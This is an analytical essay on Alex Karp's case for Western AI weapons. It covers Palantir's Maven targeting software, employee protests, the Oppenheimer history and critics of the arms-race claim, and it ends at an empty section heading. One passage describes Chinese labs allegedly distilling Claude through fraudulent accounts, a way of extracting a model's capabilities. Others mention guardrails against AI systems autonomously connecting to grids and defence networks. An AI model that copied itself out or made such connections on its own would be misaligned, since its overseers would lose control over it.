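# Alex Karp's "Oppenheimer moment" case for Western AI weapons and its critics

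## Karp, Palantir and the texts in the debate

Alex Karp is the chief executive of Palantir Technologies, an American company that sells data software to armies, intelligence agencies and businesses. In a New York Times article headlined "Our Oppenheimer Moment: The Creation of A.I. Weapons", Karp (2023) argued that the United States and its allies must press ahead with military artificial intelligence because their adversaries will do so whatever the West decides. The headline refers to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Karp and a Palantir colleague, Nicholas Zamiska, expanded the argument into a book in 2025, and the company summarized the book in 22 points in April 2026. Some critics reject both the comparison to the bomb and the claim that an arms race leaves no choice. Others object to the close partnership Karp wants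 between Silicon Valley and the military, from which Palantir earns much of its revenue.

### What Palantir sells

Karp founded Palantir in 2003 with the investor Peter Thiel and three others, and the company began by writing software for American counterterrorism analysts. It sells software that combines data its customers already hold in systems with incompatible formats, and mostly does not gather data itself. The software is built around what the company calls an ontology, a model of the customer's world that links records to the things they describe (a vehicle, a patient, an oil well) and includes the actions a user can take on each.

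Palantir's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 lists four platforms. Defence and intelligence agencies use Gotham, while companies and many government offices use Foundry for everyday data work. Apollo delivers updates to the other products wherever they run. AIP, which the company began deploying in 2023, connects large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to a customer's own data and tools.

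In 2011 a Marine officer, Drew Cukor, helped bring Palantir's software to American forces in Afghanistan, who used it to combine fingerprints, weather patterns and other information that might relate to the making of roadside bombs. The combined records showed that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times, according to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the Pentagon's main AI programme.

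Palantir took in $4.5 billion in 2025, 54 per cent of it from governments. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $2.3 billion, nearly double the figure of a year before, and it forecasts about $8.53 billion for the whole year, as Gerut (2026) reported for Fortune in *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*. Governments supplied $1.146 billion of that quarter's revenue, just under half, according to *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), an account of the earnings call by the Chinese financial portal 金融界. The US government accounted for $953 million, about two-fifths of the total, and American companies for $984 million, the first quarter in which the companies paid more than the government. Palantir is therefore no longer mainly a government contractor. Besides the Pentagon, the US agencies that hold contracts with it include the FBI, the CIA, the immigration enforcement agency ICE and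 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (Fortune, 2025).

### What the software does in a military operation

Most arguments about Palantir's military work concern one product, the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply AI to drone footage and other imagery. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how an operator uses the system.

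The system first combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals, documents, and the positions of friendly forces and civilians on a single map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models, programs trained to recognise objects in images, then search the feeds and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A human analyst reviews the label. When the user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other forces that could hit it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user chooses one, orders the strike from the same screen, and watches the result through the same feeds. Language models, available through AIP, let an analyst ask about the battlefield in ordinary English and receive suggested courses of action.

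Much of this description comes from Palantir's own documents and Pentagon demonstrations, so it shows the system working as its makers intend. The best public figure for its effect comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. CSIS reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had relied on more than 2,000. The saving in staff is impressive, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the targets were the right ones, which would be hard to establish in an exercise anyway. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, counts the corps's work with commercial firms among the positive stories in a field where complaints about how the Pentagon buys technology are more common.

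In March 2026 the US deputy defence secretary ordered that the system become a program of record, a formally approved purchase with its own line in the defence budget, and by November Palantir's chief technology officer was claiming more than 100,000 users, according to 金融界. American forces used the system that year in the war with Iran.

### The protests at Google and Microsoft

Project Maven became famous because of Google, not Palantir. Google was an early partner, and in March 2018 Gizmodo revealed that it was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google employees responded with a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times reported on it. In the letter, which IT-Online (2018) reproduced, they wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked Pichai to cancel the project and promise that neither Google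 nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. That May, Gray (2018) reported in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* that some employees had resigned in protest. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance, a promise it dropped less than seven years later.

According to Kraus, Google's algorithms went on supporting operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using them, with a different firm maintaining them, until Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and stopped its military work. Palantir had a different job, so it is a simplification to say that it picked up the work Google had put down. In 2018 Cukor, who by then ran Project Maven, had brought in Palantir, a Johns Hopkins University laboratory and a few others to build a platform on which soldiers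 could see the data and the algorithms' detections together. Palantir's prototype largely won out and became the Maven Smart System. The company needed this success because its Pentagon business had appeared to be winding down, and one member of the project told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life".

Karp uses the protest prominently in his 2023 essay as evidence that a generation of engineers has drifted away from the country that made its success possible. He describes the project Google gave up as "a critical system for planning and executing special forces operations around the world". That overstates what Maven could do in 2018. When the team first sent its algorithms to Somalia, the special operators there found them useless and unplugged them, and even after the software had begun to be useful, more than half its detections were wrong. It was improving, though, and spreading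 to more than 60 sites that year. The engineers who signed the letter were objecting as much to what the technology might become as to what it could then do, and Karp more or less agrees with them about what it might become.

A second protest followed in February 2019 at Microsoft, which had won an Army contract to adapt its augmented-reality headsets for soldiers. The headsets lay digital images over the wearer's view. "We did not sign up to develop weapons," employees wrote to management. Microsoft kept the contract. The essay mentions both protests but omits this outcome, which would have somewhat weakened its picture of an industry in retreat.

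### The summer of 2023

When Karp wrote, the loudest public argument about AI was over whether to slow it down. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available to the public, on March 14, 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the Institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. By July the letter had more than 33,000 signatures. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky went further, arguing in Time, also in March, that if anyone built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die.

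The pause letter had a narrower target than its reputation suggests. Its signatories wanted to halt the race towards ever larger general-purpose models, and they stated that they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general. The letter did not ask the Pentagon to shut down Project Maven, whose image-recognition software was a different kind of system. Karp nonetheless responds to the letter and to engineers' reluctance to do military work as if both came from the same hesitation, which is open to question.

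On Friday, July 21, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced voluntary commitments at a White House meeting with President Biden. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The promises were not legally binding. Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* opened in American cinemas the same day, and The New York Times published Karp's essay the following Tuesday. The essay doesn't mention the film, but most readers that week probably knew who Oppenheimer was.

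### Three texts, one argument

The 2023 essay appeared on July 25 under Karp's name alone. It is a short, fairly loosely structured newspaper opinion piece. Karp discloses his interest in it, writing that Palantir "has a stake in this debate" and that American and allied agencies use the company's software for target selection, mission planning and satellite reconnaissance.

*The Technological Republic: Hard Power, Soft Belief, and the Future of the West* followed in February 2025. Zamiska, the co-author, is Palantir's head of corporate affairs and legal counsel to the chief executive's office. The book has 18 chapters in four parts. "The Software Century" makes the case for AI weapons and describes how Silicon Valley grew apart from the state. "The Hollowing Out of the American Mind" blames that separation on an educated class that has lost the habit of conviction. "The Engineering Mindset"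 covers how technology companies organise themselves and what governments could learn from them, and "Rebuilding the Technological Republic" calls for a renewed national culture. Only the first part is mainly about weapons. The rest is social criticism, and reviewers have tended to judge the book as political theory. Karp invites that standard, since he holds a doctorate in social theory from Goethe University Frankfurt, awarded in 2002 for a thesis on aggression, jargon and culture that built on the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons.

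Palantir posted the 22-point summary of the book on X in April 2026, and people often call it the company's manifesto. The summary gives the book's conclusions but little of the history and reasoning behind them, so an objection to the summary may not apply to the book. It also matters who was speaking, because Karp wrote in 2023 as a chief executive with a declared interest, and by 2026 a listed company with government contracts was issuing the same views as its own.

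### Deterrence, hard power and AI weapons

Hard power is the ability to get one's way by force or the threat of it, rather than by persuasion or attraction. Much of the 2023 essay depends on its claim that "hard power in this century will be built on software".

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable losses. A weapon therefore deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it and thinks its owner might use it. Karp takes this idea from Thomas Schelling, an economist and game theorist who wrote in the 1960s that violence can coerce only if the opponent anticipates it. Schelling distinguished deterrence from "compellence", his term for using threats to make an opponent do something rather than refrain from it. Karp's remarks about negotiating from strength cover both.

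"AI weapons" is the loosest of the three terms. The 2023 essay uses it only in the headline. The body discusses military applications of AI, which range from software that helps choose targets to weapons joined with "increasingly autonomous" programs. In systems at one end of this range, such as the Maven Smart System, a machine advises and a person decides. At the other end are autonomous weapon systems, which the Pentagon's directive defines as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. The US military has worked on these too, including an aerial drone that picks out and fires on targets at sea. An argument for systems that advise does not automatically apply to autonomous weapons, because they lack the safeguard of a person who can refuse a bad recommendation.

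How well human oversight works as a safeguard depends on what the person actually does. Diplomats at the United Nations have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without even agreeing on what "autonomy" means. Meanwhile, Kraus points to evidence in Manson's book that systems under human supervision are becoming more autonomous in practice. One officer described approving the algorithm's findings in a quick run of "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it began using Maven to find Russian targets for Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and expected all of it to become automated eventually.

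## Karp's case for building AI weapons

Karp's 2023 essay moves between history, strategy and complaints about Silicon Valley, and he never sets out his reasoning in order. Put in order, it comes to something like this:

1. AI may shape the international politics of this century as nuclear arms shaped the last.
2. America's adversaries will develop military AI whatever the United States does.
3. Durable peace and successful negotiation often depend on a credible threat of force.
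4. In this century, software will be the basis of that force.
5. The engineers best able to write the software refuse to, although they owe their success to the country that needs it.
6. Therefore the state and the technology sector must work together much more closely, and press ahead with military AI instead of pausing.

Karp's argument depends most on its second premise. If rivals would hold back when the United States did, the third and fourth premises would give both sides a reason to agree on limits. Yet Karp barely defends the second premise. He writes that adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" and adds, "They will proceed." He never mentions China, and he mentions Russia only to say that Palantir never did business there. Most readers in July 2023 would have known which countries he meant, and a newspaper essay has little room for evidence. But Karp (2023)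 had more room that December in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, which he addressed to a group of senators. He named China and Russia as "rapidly integrating AI into their military operations", but again gave no examples.

The fifth premise combines a factual claim with a moral one, and the factual claim has become much less accurate. Anthropic and OpenAI are "suddenly plunging into defense work", according to Breaking Defense (2026), and Google now embraces national security work too, although Apple has declined. Karp could reply that the engineers have finally come to agree with him. That would give him less to complain about, but it wouldn't affect his moral claim that they owe the country something.

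### Schelling and the power to hurt

Karp supports his third premise by quoting Thomas Schelling, who wrote that "the power to hurt is bargaining power" and that using it is "vicious diplomacy, but diplomacy".

Schelling distinguished two ways of using violence to get something from an enemy. Suppose an army wants a hill. It can kill or drive off the soldiers holding it, which is brute force and works whether or not the enemy cooperates. Or it can threaten to bomb the enemy's capital until the government orders the soldiers to leave. The government would give up the hill to avoid the next raid, so the damage still to come matters more than the damage already done. For the threat to work, the government has to believe both that the bombers will come if it refuses and that they will stay away if it complies. Karp concludes that a country needs powerful weapons, and an evident willingness to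 use them, before it negotiates.

The quotation suits nuclear weapons better than it suits most of what Palantir sells. Software that finds and ranks targets faster mainly helps an army destroy the opposing army, which is closer to brute force than to the power to hurt. Karp writes of "the more systematic targeting and elimination of enemies on the battlefield". Such software can still deter, since a government that expects to lose a war has a good reason not to start one. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. But it works only if the enemy knows roughly how good the software is, and Karp concedes that AI's capabilities are "far less visible" than the bomb's. Unlike a missile, which an army can parade, a targeting algorithm is hard to show a rival without using it or helping the rival to counter it.

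### What Karp concedes

Karp acknowledges that joining weapons to increasingly autonomous software "necessarily brings risks". He writes that even the scientists who build language models do not know how or why they work. He also describes an experiment in which researchers asked GPT-4 to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The model suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square and resting the laptop on top of them, solving a problem that earlier models had failed to solve. Karp attributes much of the fear of AI to such fast improvement in systems nobody fully understands, and he calls these concerns "not unjustified".

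Karp therefore wants engineers and regulators to build "moats and guardrails" around the ability of AI programs to connect themselves to power grids, defence and intelligence networks, and air traffic control. He says people must make sure that the machine "remains subordinate to its creator". He considers these safeguards more urgent than policing what chatbots say.

Karp sells a product, AIP, that connects language models to military data. This seems compatible with his support for guardrails because the connections he fears are those an AI program makes "autonomously"; he wants people to decide what the program can reach. That position is coherent, but he does not say who would write or enforce the rules. Nor does he say what should happen when a guardrail makes a weapon slower than the enemy's, which is when his concession would start to require a military sacrifice.

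In his statement to the senators, Karp went slightly further, urging them to "reaffirm" the need for human oversight of AI in defence. But most of his specific recommendations concerned money and purchasing. The Pentagon had requested $1.8 billion for AI out of a budget of $842 billion, about 0.2 per cent, and he wanted the share raised to 1 per cent. He also proposed that Congress require the Pentagon to buy commercial AI software wherever a suitable product existed, which would benefit Palantir.

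### Oppenheimer and the 1939 letter

The essay begins with Oppenheimer, whom Karp credits with "a bias toward action and inquiry". He supports this with Oppenheimer's testimony to the government panel reviewing his security clearance: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." Oppenheimer added that you argue about what to do with it only after the technical success.

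This quotation is an odd choice for Karp because it explains how brilliant people can build a weapon without first deciding whether they should, and he later criticizes Silicon Valley's founders for building things without asking what needed building. He does include the other side, reporting Oppenheimer's 1947 remark that the physicists had "known sin". But he mainly uses Oppenheimer to show how large a choice engineers again face in deciding whether to continue with a technology whose power they don't yet understand.

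Karp takes his answer from the letter that Albert Einstein, working with the physicist Leo Szilard and others, sent to President Franklin Roosevelt in the summer of 1939. He likes its urgency and its proposal for "permanent contact" between the administration and the physicists. The scientists went to the government of their own accord, as he wants software engineers to do now. But Karp overstates the letter when he says Einstein urged Roosevelt to explore building a nuclear weapon "and quickly". The passage he quotes called for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action". Einstein and Szilard, who both later campaigned to limit nuclear weapons, had allowed that quick action might not be necessary.

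### One answer to two objections

Karp makes the same argument against the signatories of the pause letter and the employees who protested against military contracts, though someone could easily agree with one group and not the other. An engineer might write targeting software for the Marines and still want to delay GPT-4's successor, or might refuse all military work while training the largest model in the world.

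"They will proceed" is a fairly direct reply to the employees. If a rival army has good software and the American one doesn't, American soldiers may suffer because an engineer refused on principle to build it. It is a weaker reply to the signatories, many of whom feared systems that nobody, including their builders, could control. Winning a race to build such a system would not protect the winner. To answer that fear, Karp would have to show that it is mistaken, or that a rival's uncontrollable system would be worse than one's own, and he attempts neither. Instead he questions the motives behind some attempts to restrain language models, suggesting that they "may be driven by a distrust of the public".

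The two questions have become more closely connected since 2023. Anthropic partnered with Palantir in 2024 to offer its Claude models to the Pentagon, and *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products* (Mathews, 2026) described Palantir as the main channel through which the department had been using them. A halt to training general models would now affect the military far more than it would have affected Project Maven's image recognition in 2018. Karp therefore has a better practical reason to treat the two questions together than when he wrote the essay, but he still hasn't answered the signatories' concern about control.

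### What the book adds

Karp and Zamiska's *The Technological Republic* supplies much of the history missing from the essay and makes the debt in the fifth premise more concrete. From the late 1950s Fairchild, whose semiconductor division was in Mountain View, built reconnaissance equipment for the CIA's spy satellites. For a time after the Second World War, Santa Clara County produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. The Air Force supported the psychologist Joseph Licklider's work on his 1960 paper about cooperation between people and computers. The claim is therefore that engineers should be grateful both for living in a free country and for the public money, much of it military, that helped create their industry.

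Karp and Zamiska argue that later founders raised huge sums and hired gifted engineers "merely to build photo-sharing apps and chat interfaces". They blame the market for rewarding this and the educated class for losing interest in any national project. They also admit that dysfunction in government agencies kept many companies away. They conclude that the technology sector has an "affirmative obligation" to support the state that made its rise possible.

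A debt of this kind doesn't have to be met by building weapons. Karp and Zamiska list medicine and education among the fields that Silicon Valley neglected, so an engineer who left advertising for cancer research would presumably have met part of it. Their better argument for defence in particular is that people who refuse military work are free riders. In an adaptation of the book for the Free Press, an American online publication, they write that those who oppose such work "enjoy a peace and freedom" that depends on the military's credible threat of force. This explains why the obligation concerns the armed forces, but it doesn't show that every capable engineer must serve in this way.

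The book's main policy proposal is a new Manhattan Project for AI. Karp and Zamiska expect swarms of drones to find and kill enemies at a fraction of the cost of conventional weapons, and aircraft carriers and fighter jets to become "accessories to software". They argue that somebody will build "increasingly autonomous weapons" whether or not America does, so their case extends well beyond software that advises a human commander.

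Karp and Zamiska state the project's purpose most clearly in a passage that the Free Press version omits and that the defence analyst William Hartung quotes in an article for Common Dreams. They say that the United States and its allies should act to "retain exclusive control of the most sophisticated forms of AI for the battlefield", including targeting systems and swarms of drones and robots. This is a much larger aim than in 2023, when Karp asked only for an advantage, and it is hard to reconcile with the premise that adversaries will build these weapons whatever the West does. If they will, America can hope only to stay ahead of them. Perhaps the words "most sophisticated" are meant to resolve this conflict, but then exclusive control means little more than being ahead.

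Karp and Zamiska also give a historical reason for preserving American military supremacy. They write that "nearly a century of some version of peace" has passed without a military conflict between great powers, though the period is about eighty years. They think it unreasonable to give a single weapon all the credit, and say that American military supremacy has "undoubtedly helped". It may well have, but for the last two decades of the Cold War the Soviet Union roughly matched the United States in nuclear weapons. The peace in those decades is at least as good evidence for a balance of power as for one side's supremacy.

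### The 22-point summary

The summary Palantir posted in April 2026 had 32 million views within days. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*, reported its main points on defence. Palantir argued that the atomic age is ending and that the next era of deterrence will rest on AI. It said that Silicon Valley owes the country a "moral debt", and that American companies must build AI weapons and not give in to protesters, because adversaries won't stop for "theatrical debates", a phrase from the 2023 essay. The company also called Germany's postwar disarmament an overcorrection and said that Japan's pacifism had outlived its purpose, so it wants America's allies to have more hard power too.

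Palantir also suggested that the United States consider moving away from an all-volunteer force, so that everyone shares the risk of war. Conscription ended there in 1973, and Karp and Zamiska complain in the book that political elites have since "enlisted others to fight their wars abroad". Of all their proposals, this seems the most likely to make leaders slower to use force, since their own children might have to serve. It is slightly at odds with the forecast that drones and robots will fight wars, which would presumably put fewer of those children in danger.

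### How Karp has restated the case

Karp has repeated the argument many times, but his reasons have varied. In his 2023 statement, he told senators that a pause would be "unwise" and "impossible". He also said that America should seize its lead "independent of the behavior of America's adversaries", because AI would improve its armed forces.

Since then, Karp has based his case more on the threat from adversaries. Fortune (2024) reported that in August 2024 he was talking about a possible war on three fronts, against Russia, China and Iran, and arguing for autonomous weapons. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled American competitors, he told CNBC that technology was "not inherently good" and that the country therefore had to "run harder, run faster", according to NBC San Diego. OODA Loop's *Palantir CEO Karp says AI is dangerous* quotes a starker version from another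 CNBC interview: "either we win or China will win".

In March 2026, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon and wanted safeguards against the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. During the dispute, Karp told Mathews that he would support "very heavy" legal constraints if he knew that China, Russia and Iran wouldn't build such products. He regards it as a fact that they will, so he wants the Pentagon to have "wide license".

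In a stronger remark that also circulated that week, Karp says that without adversaries he would be "very in favor of pausing this technology completely", but the quote is poorly sourced. gentic.news' *Palantir CEO's Stark Warning* (2026), an AI-generated article dated March 13, 2026, attributes it to an X post by the commentator Rohan Paul, dates that post to May 28, 2025, and identifies no interview. The Fortune interview is a safer guide to his view. In it he was discussing legal limits on military AI, not a halt to AI development, a distinction that the 2023 essay blurs.

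Even the weaker remark makes Karp's position more conditional than it was in 2023. If he would accept heavy constraints provided rivals did too, then the military benefits of AI alone do not settle the matter for him, and his position depends on what rivals would do. He does not explain how anyone could find that out.

In another way, Karp now asks for more than he did in the essay, which called on engineers to work with the military. "Wide license" means that their companies should also let the military decide how to use the results. He limits this license to use against foreign enemies. He told Mathews that he was "totally in favor" of restrictions for agencies operating inside the United States, and he proposed that Silicon Valley companies form a consortium to impose them. He has also added a warning to his appeal to duty. At a technology summit that month, he said that if the industry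 takes everyone's white-collar jobs and also fails the military, its technology will be nationalised (Fortune, 2026).

By September 2026 Karp was applying the argument to whole economies. In a conversation with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, mostly about electricity, data and computing power, he said that AI was not "100 per cent good" but that "being left behind is probably the biggest danger now". IANS's *Being left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries* (2026) also quotes him rejecting "the doom message", which he accused an unnamed company of spreading every day. He granted that it contained "elements of truth" but complained that it had frightened people and caused political problems. In 2023 he had treated fear of AI as a reason to build guardrails, but now he treated it mainly as an obstacle to adoption. The wider claim needs its own support, because an argument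 about deterring armies doesn't show that a country is in danger if its businesses adopt AI slowly.

### Supporters outside Palantir

The jacket and opening pages of Karp and Zamiska's *The Technological Republic* carry praise from several people with experience of defence or its history. James Mattis, a retired Marine general and former US defence secretary, agrees that a technical elite has drifted into shopping websites and photo-sharing apps. He warns that business success will mean little if the country neglects threats to its existence, though he notes that readers may not agree with every observation in the book. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, wants democracies to keep their lead in AI. The historian Niall Ferguson welcomes a new Manhattan Project to secure American victory in future wars, and the biographer Walter Isaacson wants industry and government to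 cooperate again as they did in the Second World War. Publishers print endorsements to sell books, so the praise is better evidence that these people sympathise with the book than that they examined it critically.

Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, called the book "essential reading" in the paperback edition. He had independently reached a similar view on the pause. The day after the essay appeared, Meyer (2023) reported in *Palantir’s Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex* that Schmidt also opposed a pause, arguing that it would benefit China.

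The idea of a new Manhattan Project also has official support. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended one in November 2024, three months before the book came out, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright echoed the call in July 2025. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes the commission's proposal as a centralised, state-led effort to win a long technological competition with China. That goal is broader than building weapons, and someone could support it without accepting Karp's view of what engineers owe the military.

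## Critics of the arms race claim and of the Oppenheimer comparison

Karp's supporters remember the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a triumph of cooperation between scientists and the state. Several of the scientists who helped to start or run it later tried to limit its consequences. About two months after Karp's essay appeared, the magazine of Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, published Afina's (2023) *How to deal with military AI's Oppenheimer moment*. Afina objected that Karp never mentions Oppenheimer's deep concern about starting a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. The objection is fair, because Karp reports that Oppenheimer felt guilt but not that he spent years trying to prevent the race that followed.

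### What the scientists wanted

Leo Szilard, who had helped write the 1939 letter to Roosevelt, changed course first. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless he had published the surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. They wrote that they had feared a German bomb, and that Germany's defeat had ended that danger. They also warned that if rival powers acquired such weapons without any control, American cities would face a constant risk of sudden annihilation. Truman didn't see the petition before the bombs fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

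The danger from Germany had been slight for years. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and handed the research back to a civilian council. By the end of the war, Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues had not built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had done in December 1942. In late 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how weak the German effort was, but the Manhattan Project continued. Albert Einstein told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. He later called signing the letter a great mistake, though he thought the fear of a German bomb partly excused it.

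In 1939 it was reasonable to fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission only months earlier, and nobody outside Germany could tell how the work was going. But Germany largely gave up on building a bomb, and by the time the Americans learned this, their own project had so much momentum that it made little difference. A country that builds AI weapons because, as Karp argues, its adversaries "will proceed" needs a way to check periodically that this is still true.

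Oppenheimer's own record is mixed. In June 1945 he and three other scientific advisers told the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb. Within a year he was working for international control of the technology, as the leading scientist among the consultants who drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946. The consultants started from the problem that a country running an honest power programme can take most of the steps towards a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions. They proposed giving an international authority sole charge of every dangerous step, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material, and leaving nations only safe work. A secret enrichment plant would then break the agreement whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge what it was for.

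In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, Oppenheimer chaired the committee that unanimously advised the US Atomic Energy Commission against rushing to develop a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer and five others wrote that such a bomb might become "a weapon of genocide". They also addressed an argument almost identical to the one Karp would make 74 years later, that the Russians might build one. They replied that "our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them", and that the US could retaliate against a Soviet attack with its existing atomic bombs. Fermi and Isidor Rabi separately proposed that countries pledge not to build the weapon. They thought instruments could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

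Karp quotes Oppenheimer's remark about "technically sweet" ideas to show a bias toward action. Oppenheimer made it in 1954, while a government panel was questioning him about his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. He was considering how his committee might have responded in 1949 if physicists had already found the better design that came later. The remark does suggest that he might have gone along with the bomb, but Karp's example of boldness comes from Oppenheimer's explanation of why he had opposed it.

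### What the history offers Karp

The 1946 plan failed. Bernard Baruch added punishments that no country could veto and presented the revised version to the United Nations. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and the talks were deadlocked by the end of the year. Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945, and spies had given his scientists the American design. The scientists tested a close copy on August 29, 1949.

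Restraint over the hydrogen bomb might not have worked either. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet one and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness and gone ahead with its own bomb. In January 1950, Truman ordered the American work to continue. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union carried out its first thermonuclear test nine months later.

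Karp could therefore tell the whole story and still conclude that rivals proceed. He would have more trouble answering the committee's other point, which didn't depend on Soviet goodwill. If the United States could already deter an attack with its existing weapons, a Soviet hydrogen bomb was a weaker reason to build an American one. Karp doesn't ask how much AI weapons would add to the deterrence nuclear weapons already provide.

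Afina concedes that "the AI genie is out of the bottle" and that states find arms control agreements "incredibly difficult to negotiate" even when millions of lives are at stake. Afina wants binding rules for the companies that build military AI, not a halt. In this objection, Afina corrects Karp's history but doesn't challenge his claim that rivals will build these weapons.

### Whether America could keep its lead

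Karp and Zamiska's hope that the United States and its allies will "retain exclusive control" of the best military AI is easier to criticize. In *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren’t Just Greedy—They’re Bloodthirsty*, Hartung (2025) compares it with the belief, held by opponents of international control of nuclear weapons after 1945, that America could stay ahead permanently. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons.

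Hartung also places AI weapons in a line of supposed miracle weapons, including the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam and Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles. He argues that either the technology didn't work as promised, the enemy found cheap countermeasures, or factors such as morale and local knowledge decided the war. The list is a little selective. It includes the precision weapons and networks of the 1991 Gulf War, which the American-led coalition won in weeks, although similar technology did not bring success later in Afghanistan.

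Evidence about AI models mostly supports him. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Such percentages can make models look closer than they are, because two systems that pass nearly every question will score alike even if one is much better at harder work. But people who take the American lead seriously also think it is short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written in December for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) judges that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development and that the US lead over China is "nowhere near that long".

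Distillation is one reason such a lead is hard to keep. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains another model on the answers. This gives the developer some of the benefit of the original research without repeating it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. The method requires a stronger model to copy, so it is more useful for catching up than for overtaking.

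The United States has a firmer lead in hardware. Anthropic, which competes with those laboratories, argues that democracies have a "substantial lead in compute", the processing power that training requires, and that their main task is not to squander it. Speaking for the company in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. DeepSeek's chief executive has largely agreed. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, speaking at a debate, quoted him as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on chip shipments were.

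Advanced chips reach China despite US export controls. Transcend's *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* describes Southeast Asian states as a critical conduit for them. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. That same month President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, one of the chips involved in the case. Phenomenal World (2025) judges the controls at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

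Exclusive control therefore looks out of reach, but a lead of some months looks achievable and may be enough for the 2023 essay's argument. The value of that lead depends on how fast an army can put a new model to use. If fielding it takes years, a rival may have an equivalent model before the first one reaches the troops.

Hartung's nuclear comparison could prove wrong if a small lead in AI keeps growing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a school of thought that expects this to happen once AI takes over AI research. Progress would then depend mainly on how good a country's existing systems were at that research, so the leader would improve fastest. The atomic bomb had no such effect, because owning one did not help anyone to design the next. Even Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and one of the best-known critics of talk about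 an AI race, considers it plausible, in a passage the paper quotes, that AI will reach a point where the leader can hold its advantage indefinitely.

Such a lead would bring its own danger. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI would let the United States overpower a nuclear-armed rival, because the United States would have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a bearable level. But they argue that a rival that merely believed this was possible might attack first. They therefore want American leaders to consider how to credibly promise not to use such power to threaten other countries' survival. A public commitment to exclusive control of the century's most powerful weapons would make that promise harder to believe.

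### Whether China is racing

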